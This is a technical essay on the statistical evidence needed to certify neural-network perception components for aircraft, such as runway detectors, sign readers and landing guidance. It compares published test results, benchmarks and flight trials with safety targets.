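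Learned components also tend to have looser targets than the systems Butler and Finelli considered. Their hardest category covers failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing a monitored detector against a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach takes 30,000 approaches, which is expensive but possible. The classic results therefore rule out testing a network to the standard of a flight control system, but they don't rule out testing when the rest of the system catches most of the network's errors.

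### Pai's 26,393 images

Pai calculates a much smaller test than 30 million, but for a different quantity. For n independent images, he uses the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers a true error below the measured one:

P(|true error − measured error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the tolerance. If the probability on the left must not exceed δ, the number of images has to satisfy

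n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The miss rates Pai allows in the test and in use differ by 0.024. He halves this difference as a safety margin, so ε = 0.012, and chooses δ = 0.001. The test then needs 7.6009 / 0.000288 images, which rounds up to 26,393. Halving the difference quadruples the number of images, because n is proportional to 1/ε².

Pai sets δ in proportion to the safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The similarity means little, because the objective limits how often the alert fails in flight, while δ is the chance that the test gives a misleading result.

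If the network misses 10 percent of these images, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that its true average miss rate is between 8.8 and 11.2 percent. The tester can use this range to help decide whether the network meets its own requirement. But the range does not measure how the misses are distributed, so it cannot show how often the component fails to confirm a sign.

If the tester obtains the 26,393 images by cutting video into sequences of twelve, there are only about 2,200 sequences. Even if the component confirmed the sign in all of them, the zero-failure rule would only show that it fails on fewer than about 1 sign in 730, a bound nearly seven times the limit. The images within each sequence are also correlated, so they would not meet the independence assumption of Hoeffding's inequality.

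To satisfy it, the tester would have to take each image from a separate encounter. But a tester with 26,393 separate encounters could keep all twelve images from each and count failed confirmations directly. The table above shows that 23,700 encounters are enough if there is one failure, so this collection would be large enough to test the safety limit itself, which is more useful than measuring the average miss rate.

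Pai describes the figure of 26,393 images as pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors. The normal approximation to the binomial, which he mentions as an alternative, gives about 6,800. Showing a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence would take at least 37 million trials using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 15,000 under the zero-failure rule.

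He also suggests using the procedure to choose the size of the training set, but the inequality applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data, and training chooses the model to fit the data. A simple correction adds the logarithm of the number of models that training could have produced. Even for the runway-alignment network studied by Paul and colleagues, which has 2,256 weights, the corrected formula gives about 174 million training images at Pai's tolerance if each weight is a 32-bit number. Networks often generalise well from far fewer images, so this bound is much too loose to be a practical guide, but the uncorrected figure does not provide a guarantee when the data are used for training.

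### Larger datasets

All these sample sizes assume that the test data are a random sample of what the component will meet in service. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are almost never random samples, and that making them larger does not help.

A random sample of 15,000 encounters is just as informative whether a billion or 10⁴⁰⁰ are possible, because the zero-failure rule does not depend on the size of the population. Part of their argument is that even a billion images are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, but this matters less than they think.

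Their objection to filling a quota for each kind of image with convenient examples is much stronger. Quota sampling gives reliable results only if, among other conditions, the tester knows the true size of each group and chooses almost at random within it. In a classic case they cite, a non-random sample of Italian towns gave poor estimates of everything its designers had not deliberately balanced.

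Collecting more data does not reduce this kind of error. Suppose a detector fails only on wet runways at night, and such landings are half as common in the dataset as in service. The measured failure rate will then be half the true one, whether the dataset contains 10,000 approaches or a billion. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend judging how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. That seems too pessimistic for aviation, where an airline can record every approach it flies, but their criticism applies fully to datasets of images chosen because they were easy to obtain.

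The number of images can also be misleading, because many can come from the same flight. Durand and colleagues assembled about 36,000 images for their runway detector and kept 3,488 real ones, from nine flights, for the final test. If each flight supplied one approach and the detector succeeded on all nine, the test would only exclude failure rates above 28 percent per approach, at 95 percent confidence, while their limit is 0.01 percent.

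### Simulation that looks for failures

In random testing, nearly all the cases are ones the component handles well. Testers can instead use a simulator to focus on cases the component might get wrong, then correct the estimated failure probability for that selection. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method, developed at Stanford with the company Xwing. Durand and colleagues built their certification argument around it.

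Two numbers describe each approach image: the angle of the descent path and the distance to the runway. An operating model gives the likelihood of each combination. The X-Plane flight simulator produces an image for any pair of values, and the detector either finds the runway or misses it.

The algorithm fits a surrogate, which is a statistical model that predicts the chance of a miss at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, it selects three new points:

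- a point where the surrogate is uncertain, with preference for conditions that are common in service
- a point near the predicted boundary between hits and misses
- a point drawn from the region where the surrogate predicts misses, again favouring common conditions

After the last round, the researchers evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points and add up the likelihood of those where it predicts a miss:

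P(miss) ≈ Σ p(x) × g(x) / Σ p(x)

Here p(x) is the likelihood of point x under the operating model, and g(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a miss and 0 otherwise. The weighting matters because the algorithm is designed to find failures. In 333 rounds it tested 999 images, and the detector missed the runway in 571 of them. Most of those misses occurred in unusual conditions, so the estimated probability was only 5.8 × 10⁻³. Sampling 999 images at random from the operating model would have produced about six misses.

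On a test problem with a known answer and a failure region of similar shape, the estimate was within 1 percent of the true value after 999 evaluations. Other ways of choosing the points gave errors of 26 to 58 percent. This is good evidence that the search is efficient, but the test problem had only two dimensions and a smooth boundary.

The figure of 5.8 × 10⁻³ is a miss probability per image, because each simulated trial is a single image at one point on the approach. Durand and colleagues compare it with their requirement of 10⁻⁴ per approach and conclude that the detector falls short, although the two numbers have different units. Converting the estimate to a rate per approach would again require knowing how misses combine and how many the tracking software can tolerate.

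Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate also depends on the operating model. They assume that descent angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, while Durand and colleagues use 0.3. If a detector failed whenever the angle exceeded 4.5 degrees, its failure probability would be 1.3 × 10⁻³ under the first assumption and 3 × 10⁻⁷ under the second, more than 4,000 times lower. Yet Durand and colleagues report the same estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, after only 33 rounds and with a different distribution of distances. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so one of the papers may describe its settings incorrectly.

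The method is better at rejecting a component than at approving one. A region of failures in realistic conditions is a good reason to reject a detector, however few images it took to find. To approve the detector, engineers have to believe that the search missed no such region. Durand and colleagues suggest that the detector would meet the 10⁻⁴ limit if it operated only within two nautical miles of the runway. But a simulation that varies only distance and descent angle would not reveal a small region of failures within that range that depended on something else, perhaps the angle of the sun.

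Moss and colleagues say they could add roll angle, weather, time of day and different airports. Each addition would make the space harder to cover, and the grid they use for two dimensions would be impractical for six. The method relies on three assumptions instead of flight hours: that the simulated images affect the network as real ones do, that the operating model is right, and that the detector behaves similarly at neighbouring points. Flight tests can check the first assumption, and Moss and colleagues propose flying some of the simulated points that are safe to fly and comparing the detector's outputs in flight and in simulation.

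### Starting from prior evidence

A carefully developed component seems to deserve more trust than one of unknown origin. Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to express this trust as a prior probability and update it with test results.

Suppose the target is a chance of at most 10⁻⁷ that the next landing fails. If engineers treat every failure probability as equally likely beforehand, they need about 10 million landings without a failure. (The zero-failure rule requires 30 million because it is based on 95 percent confidence instead of an average.) If they are already 90 percent sure that the component never fails within its ODD, and make the worst possible assumption about its failure rate otherwise, they need about 390,000. If they are 99 percent sure, they need 37,000.

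The prior belief takes the place of more than 9 million landings, so someone has to justify it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) considers how far to trust assessments that software has no faults. Strigini's 2025 presentation, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives reason for caution, describing the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

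The belief is even harder to justify for a learned component. A developer of conventional software can reasonably hope that no faults remain, but the developer of a sign detector that misses one image in ten would have to argue that seven misses never fall within the same twelve images, under any conditions in the ODD. Experience with earlier versions of the network could support a weaker prior, if engineers can show that the new version resembles the earlier ones in the ways that cause failures. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level one can demonstrate, but not by enough to solve the problem.

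### Proof within fixed bounds

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases without any trials. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses such a proof for small networks that tell an aircraft how to climb, descend or turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 nodes.

Verification software calculates which instructions a network could give for any input in a given range. The researchers then combine those instructions with every movement the aircraft could make to find all the positions the aircraft could reach. When an exact calculation is too hard, the method also includes some positions the aircraft could not reach. If even this larger set contains no near collision, the real system cannot produce one.

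Unlike a Safety Net, the network does not have to agree with the table it replaces. The vertical networks gave the table's instruction only 94.9 percent of the time, yet Julian and Kochenderfer could still prove that networks of this type are safe. Evidently, some disagreements do not affect whether the aircraft collide.

The proof holds only while the aircraft move within set bounds. In the vertical case, the other aircraft flies level. In the horizontal case, both aircraft keep fixed speeds and turn no faster than specified rates. Relaxing these bounds until the proof failed showed how much variation the system can tolerate. The analysis also allowed for slow pilot responses and sensor errors.

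An assumption about how aircraft move thus replaces the missing flight hours. This is an improvement because engineers can check the assumption against records of existing traffic without flying the new system. The zero-failure rule still applies to those records, so three million hours without a violation of the assumption would support a violation rate of at most one in a million hours.

The bounds are hard to state for a camera because no formula describes every runway image. Durand and colleagues note that most verification methods deal with small changes to individual pixels, which can represent sensor noise but not a change in the weather. They also note that the tools are too slow for networks of realistic size. A proof might show that noise does not change the detector's output for a particular photograph, but engineers would still have to assume that the photographs they chose represent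 the approaches that aircraft will fly.

### Counting failures in service

In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. That is more than any test programme would fly, but only a thirtieth of what the zero-failure rule requires for 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per landing, the same number of aircraft making five landings a day each would need 16 years.

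Relying on service experience means accepting the component before the evidence exists. If engineers know only that a system has run for t hours without a failure, and treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is one half. A million failure-free hours are therefore a reasonable basis for expecting tens of thousands more, but not a billion.

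An airline can reduce the danger by first carrying the detector unconnected to the aircraft's systems, so that its errors harm nobody and every landing still counts as a trial. This works only if something else notices the errors. If the checking equipment recognises a fraction d of the failures, the rule becomes

n ≈ 3 / (d × p)

With d = 0.5, the airline needs twice as many landings. If satellite navigation provides the comparison, d could be close to 1 for a position error of 100 metres and close to 0 for an error of 2 metres. It would also be close to 0 for any error that comes from a runway record that both systems use.

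The landings also have to come from one unchanged version of the component, under constant conditions. In the example above, a manufacturer that retrains its network every year would have 1.8 million landings on each version, enough to support a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. To claim a stricter limit, it would have to argue that the new network is at least as safe as the old one in every situation that matters, including those in which neither has been used.

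## How measured perception components compare with their targets

An authority can judge a learned component only if its failure rate and its target are in the same unit. Published studies tend to supply only one of the two. The newest runway benchmark has tens of thousands of test images but no safety target. A 2021 study for the FAA includes severity classes and uses real flights, but it covers only eighteen approaches.

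### What a benchmark score measures

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) tested networks that draw a box around every runway in an image. In a landing system, later stages would find the runway's corners inside the box and use them to calculate the aircraft's position. The dataset has about 110,000 synthetic images of roughly 260 major airports, taken from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. The images show approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, all in optimal weather. The researchers reserved half of the airports for testing, so no test runway appears in the training data.

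The main score for runway-detection networks is average precision. A tester ranks a network's boxes by confidence and works down the list, plotting precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of runways found). Average precision is the area under this curve. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A network trained on runways inside the ODD scored 0.967 on 53,610 such runways.

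The score combines results from many confidence thresholds, while an aircraft would use only one, so it doesn't mean that the network gets 3.3 percent of runways wrong. The network drew 80,002 boxes, but the test images contain only 61,788 labelled runways, including those just outside the ODD. At least 18,214 boxes were therefore duplicates, unlabelled runways or things that are not runways. A second network, which also trained on runways just outside the ODD, drew at least 38,716 surplus boxes. Yet it scored slightly higher than the first, 0.969 against 0.965, on a metric that Bougacha and colleagues designed to compare the two fairly. Surplus boxes with low confidence lower the score only slightly, and an aircraft would discard them. But an engineer can't tell from the score how many surplus boxes would remain above the chosen threshold.

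The score also depends on which runways count. The first network's score falls from 0.967 to 0.908 if the tester includes every runway just outside the ODD. It rises to 0.965 on the new metric, which uses the near-boundary runways that give the best result, selected after the test. This is a sensible way to compare networks trained differently, but after a flight nobody can choose which misses count.

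The score also depends on how much overlap the tester requires. If the requirement is one half, a box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still count as correct. Raising the requirement to three quarters lowers the score from 0.967 to 0.812 for the same boxes. The right tolerance depends on how much error the next stage can tolerate.

The researchers drew the positions and angles for the test images uniformly from the permitted ranges rather than from real approaches, so an aircraft banked at 30 degrees is as common in the farthest segment as one flying level. That probably makes the test harder than normal flying, while the perfect weather makes it easier. The test also covers only roughly 490 runways, half of the about 980 that the dataset started from. By the zero-failure rule, even a perfect record on all of them would only show that the network fails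 on fewer than 1 runway in 160.

The most useful result for safety may be the comparison between image sources. A network trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average. The benchmark does not include images from a real camera, which would in effect be a sixth source. Bougacha and colleagues assign no severity, DAL or safety target to their detector and offer its scores as a baseline for other researchers.

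### Runway signs

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* describes the sign reader that led to Pai's taxiing example, a single network used for three purposes. Its DAL is D for advice, C for warnings and braking, and B or A for autonomous steering. From the start, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel required 95 percent precision for all three purposes, but they say they chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily.

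The paper defines precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present, which is normally called recall. A network could therefore meet the requirement while raising many false alarms. A separate robustness test covers images without signs. It also counts failing to detect a sign in poor light as correct, which is reasonable if the ODD excludes such conditions but doesn't show that the network can detect signs in them.

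The network scored above 99 percent on about 150 synthetic and 50 real images. If each image contained one sign, it missed at most one. With one miss in 200, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 percent, which meets the requirement. If the miss was among the 50 real images, the miss rate for real images could be as high as 11 percent. These intervals are also too favourable, because Dmitriev and colleagues used the synthetic test images during development, adding training images until the network passed on the test images.

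The result is a miss rate per sign in a single image, so it can't be compared with a limit on failures per flight or per sign passed. The 2024 braking study and Pai's corrections to it followed from this work and replaced the arbitrary 95 percent with a requirement derived from a safety objective.

### From missed images to lost tracks

Tracking software determines how errors in single images translate into system errors. EASA and Daedalean examined this for a detector that looks for other aircraft in camera images. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024; first issued in 2021), covers the detector's hazard assessment and how to combine its neural network with a tracker. The report's summary presents conclusions about method but no measured error rate.

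Daedalean's visual landing system uses the same kind of detector to find the runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar tracking analysis for this system. The tracker starts following an object after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. While following an object, it predicts where the object should appear next and accepts only detections close to that point.

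Suppose the network misses the runway in 10 percent of images, and the misses are independent. At six images a second, a five-minute track has 1,800 images. The expected number of runs of k misses is approximately

1,800 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ

If the tracker stops tracking after five misses, the chance of losing the runway at least once is about 0.016. If it stops after ten, the chance is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. With the longer wait, however, the system relies on a predicted position instead of a measured one for up to 1.7 seconds.

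Balduzzi and colleagues assume independence for simplicity and say that a complete assessment would include correlations. Correlations change the result greatly. Position errors in the same system lasted about three seconds. If misses stayed correlated for that long, a model that switches between hits and misses at that pace, with the same 10 percent average miss rate, would have the tracker that waits for ten misses lose the runway about seven times in five minutes. This illustrates the effect but is not an estimate for the detector, because the three-second figure comes from a different network in the chain.

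False tracks show the same weakness, and here there is an observed case. If false detections appear at random places in the image, the chance that several in a row fall close enough together to form a track is at most

(A × p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of a false detection in an image, A is the share of the image area in which the detections must fall, and n is the number required. With invented values of p = 0.1, A = 0.01 and n = 5, the result is 10⁻¹⁵. Yet during little more than three hours of test flying, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the two ends of a runway. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the river stays in the same place from one image to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues classify such errors as systematic and expect good training data to eliminate them.

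The traffic study has mainly influenced regulation. Cima and colleagues developed it in parallel with EASA's first guidance on machine learning, and each informed the other. According to Avionics News (2023), the guidance EASA issued in December 2021 requires applicants to follow the W-shaped process developed in the two organisations' joint projects.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated the landing system to the FAA on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing. One network finds the runway and draws a box around it, which software then enlarges to three times its size. The loose boxes that a benchmark accepts may therefore do little harm here. A second network extracts six numbers describing the runway's shape. Conventional software turns these into a position, using the runway's width from a database, and a Kalman filter smooths the result by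 combining each measurement with a prediction of the aircraft's movement. The ODD covers the stretch from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before a hard runway, with at least four kilometres of visibility and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

Balduzzi and colleagues report these results for the eighteen approaches, not counting the landings back at base:

| Runway | In training data? | Approaches | Result |
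|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | Yes | 4 | Good guidance, but the system lost the runway for a few seconds during two approaches with deliberately sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | No | 4 | Good guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | No | 3 | Good guidance despite sun glare, but slightly wrong distance and altitude on at least one |
| Sebastian 23 | A little | 7 | Guidance began later as the light faded |

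On the two approaches without guidance, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. It gave no position because its estimated uncertainty was high, which is much better than guiding the pilot to the wrong runway. Accounts of the evening flight conflict. The FAA pilots said the system failed to detect a runway they could see, but according to the report it still gave useful guidance on the last approach to Sebastian, when the runway was barely visible.

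The aircraft carried a prototype whose computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds, which explains the losses during sharp turns. The monitor for unfamiliar images was not yet working. Some of these approaches were much harder than normal ones.

GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, was the only reference for the true position. The report measures the glide slope from a point one kilometre beyond the start of the runway, so a 10-metre height error at the end of the guided approach changes the measured angle by almost 0.4 degrees. The system's output stayed within 0.3 degrees of GPS for most of the first approach, so part of that difference may be GPS error. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for developing landing systems for very poor visibility, avoids this problem by calculating the true runway position in each image from known geometry. It can't replace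 a better reference in flight, though.

*Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a Daedalean press text published by AVweb, says the system performed well and spotted a runway it hadn't been trained on from almost five kilometres away. The text doesn't mention the two approaches without guidance. Daedalean intended the system as optional backup equipment for light aircraft during a GPS outage, and the FAA could use the results in developing its certification policy.

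### Position errors that last for seconds

Balduzzi and colleagues also tried to predict the system's performance from that of the second network, which would reduce the need for flight tests. They divided each error by the network's predicted uncertainty, calculated bounds on the average and spread of these ratios, and fed random errors with those properties into a simulated approach. The filter removed nearly all the large outliers. They show twenty simulated runs of each of two approaches and say that a full analysis would need many more.

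The bounds depend on several favourable assumptions. The errors come from validation images, and the researchers "optimistically" assume that a test set of a million images would give the same values. They also acknowledge leaving out one runway where the errors had a clear bias, probably because of a lack of training data. The bounds therefore exclude the most important case, since a pilot approaching a runway of that kind would get the biased guidance.

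The simulation also treats errors in successive images as independent, which makes the filter look better than it is. The researchers found that errors stayed correlated for about three seconds on the training approaches, and for six seconds for one of the six quantities on one validation approach. Averaging 18 images, or three seconds of video, would reduce the typical error by a factor of about 4.2 if the errors were independent, but would hardly help if the error were nearly the same in all 18.

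The same correlation weakens the hypothetical test. A million images correspond to 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and the researchers estimate that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. With a correlation time of three seconds, the million images contain as much information about the average error as roughly 56,000 independent images, so the margins around the estimates are about four times wider than if all the images were independent.

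Romeo Valentin, one of the report's authors, has since worked on the problem at Stanford. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate a limit on the position error for each image, as satellite navigation receivers do. If this protection level is larger than the error the aircraft can tolerate, called the alert limit, the system declares itself unavailable. The probability they want to bound is

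P(error > alert limit, and the monitor raises no alarm)

Engineers calculate the risk of misleading output so that they can compare it with a safety objective. They list possible faults, such as one misplaced runway corner, and assign a probability to each. They then require the combined risk from all listed faults, plus an allowance for unlisted ones, to stay within a fixed budget.

The method assumes that ordinary errors follow a normal distribution. Valentin and colleagues found in 2025 that their monitor's statistic closely matched the theory on normal images, but such a match provides little evidence about very rare errors. The method also needs fault probabilities, which for a learned corner detector are failure rates that have to be measured. The allowance for unlisted faults could be hard to justify, as the approaches to Vero Beach 12L show. The geometric check cannot catch a detector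 that picks a parallel runway of the same size, and if that happens more often than the whole budget allows, no protection level can meet the target. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on an example runway, not in flight.

### Judging the landing system as an adviser

Of these systems, Daedalean's comes closest to having all the data needed to judge it against a target. The severity classes, flight results and correlation time below are published. The targets come from the FAA's figures for small aeroplanes. Matching those figures to this system is an assumption, and so is the rule for converting them to a limit per approach.

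In the advisory role, the system shows guidance on a display while the pilot looks at the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues rate a loss of guidance as minor, because the pilot can land by eye. They rate unflagged wrong guidance as major, and assign the guidance function DAL C. For an aeroplane with one piston engine, the FAA's limits are 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor condition and 10⁻⁴ for a major one. If each flight has one approach and the FAA's one-hour rule applies, the system may lose guidance on at most one approach in 1,000 and give unflagged wrong guidance on at most one in 10,000.

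The system gave no guidance on 2 of 18 approaches, or 11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 35 percent. Including the two brief interruptions would make it 4 of 18. Even the lower end of the interval is 14 times the limit, so the prototype clearly fails to meet it. This need not prevent approval, since the FAA uses its limit for minor conditions only as a reference on large aeroplanes and might do the same here. However, the backup would often be unavailable when a pilot wanted it.

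Whether the system meets its target for misleading guidance depends on what counts as an error. At Vero Beach 12R, the database had a slightly wrong runway width, so the system underestimated the distance and altitude without any warning. Balduzzi and colleagues use this event as an example of the major failure condition. If it counts as one failure in 18, the confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.14 to 27 percent, and the system fails because the whole interval is above the limit of 0.01 percent.

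But the event was probably harmless. The system scales its position by the runway's width, so a width that is 5 percent too small makes both distance and altitude 5 percent too small. The angle of descent stays the same, so a pilot following it would still be on the right path. It is more reasonable not to count such a small offset as a major failure. That leaves no failures in 18 approaches and an interval from 0 to 19 percent. The limit lies inside this interval, so the flights don't show whether the system meets it.

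Correlated errors weaken the evidence further. Both approaches without guidance were to the same runway, and a wrong runway width in the database affects every approach to that runway. The eighteen approaches used only four runways at two airports. If each runway counts as one trial, a record without failures gives an interval of 0 to 60 percent for the failure rate.

Some conditions were never tested. All the flights took place in Florida on one day. The development data had no desert backgrounds, no runways wider than 50 metres, and too little bad weather. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided the permitted range of positions into 1,000 cells, about 30 percent contained no images, mostly because flying there would be dangerous. Those positions are rare in normal use, so the untested share of approaches will be much smaller than 30 percent. If it is 1 percent, and the authority cautiously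 assumes that the system misleads the pilot on all of those approaches, they alone would put the failure rate at 100 times the limit. The developer would have to test those conditions, exclude them from the ODD and detect them in flight, or argue convincingly that the network behaves there as it does elsewhere.

The system has not been shown to meet its target for misleading guidance, even in an advisory role. To show through testing alone that it meets the target, the developer would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. At eighteen approaches a day per aircraft, that would take four and a half years with one aircraft or a few months with twenty. The developer would have to fly them on many different runways with the finished system, because results from the 2021 prototype do not carry over to a version with a faster computer and a working monitor.

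### When the same system steers

If the output goes to an autopilot on an aircraft without a pilot, the networks and their error rates stay the same. But no pilot is looking out of the window to notice a wrong position, and following one could fly the aircraft into the ground. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore rate undetected wrong guidance as catastrophic. The table shows the consequences and the number of failure-free approaches needed for 95 percent confidence. Applying these limits to an aircraft without a pilot is again an assumption.

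| | Advises the pilot | Steers the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected wrong guidance | Major | Catastrophic |
| DAL of the guidance function | C | A |
| Limit per approach, light aeroplane | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Approaches needed | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Limit per approach, large aeroplane | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Approaches needed | 300,000 | 3 billion |

For the light aeroplane, the test would now take one aircraft more than 450 years. Level A is also stricter than level C, which the FAA typically expects for a system on such an aeroplane that could cause a catastrophe. EASA will not initially accept a learned component at level A.

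Losing guidance also becomes hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁵, if no other system detects the loss. A detected loss is still minor, because the aircraft can break off the approach or land another way. The limit that applies to the two approaches without guidance at Vero Beach therefore depends on whether the system reliably reports that it has no position, and there were too few flight tests to establish that.

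Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the autonomous version needs an independent cross-check. If that cross-check missed 1 in 100 of the wrong positions the landing system actually produces, the system on a light aeroplane could give a wrong position on one approach in 10,000, the same rate allowed for the advisory version. To achieve this, the cross-check could not use the same database or rely on the same view of the runway.
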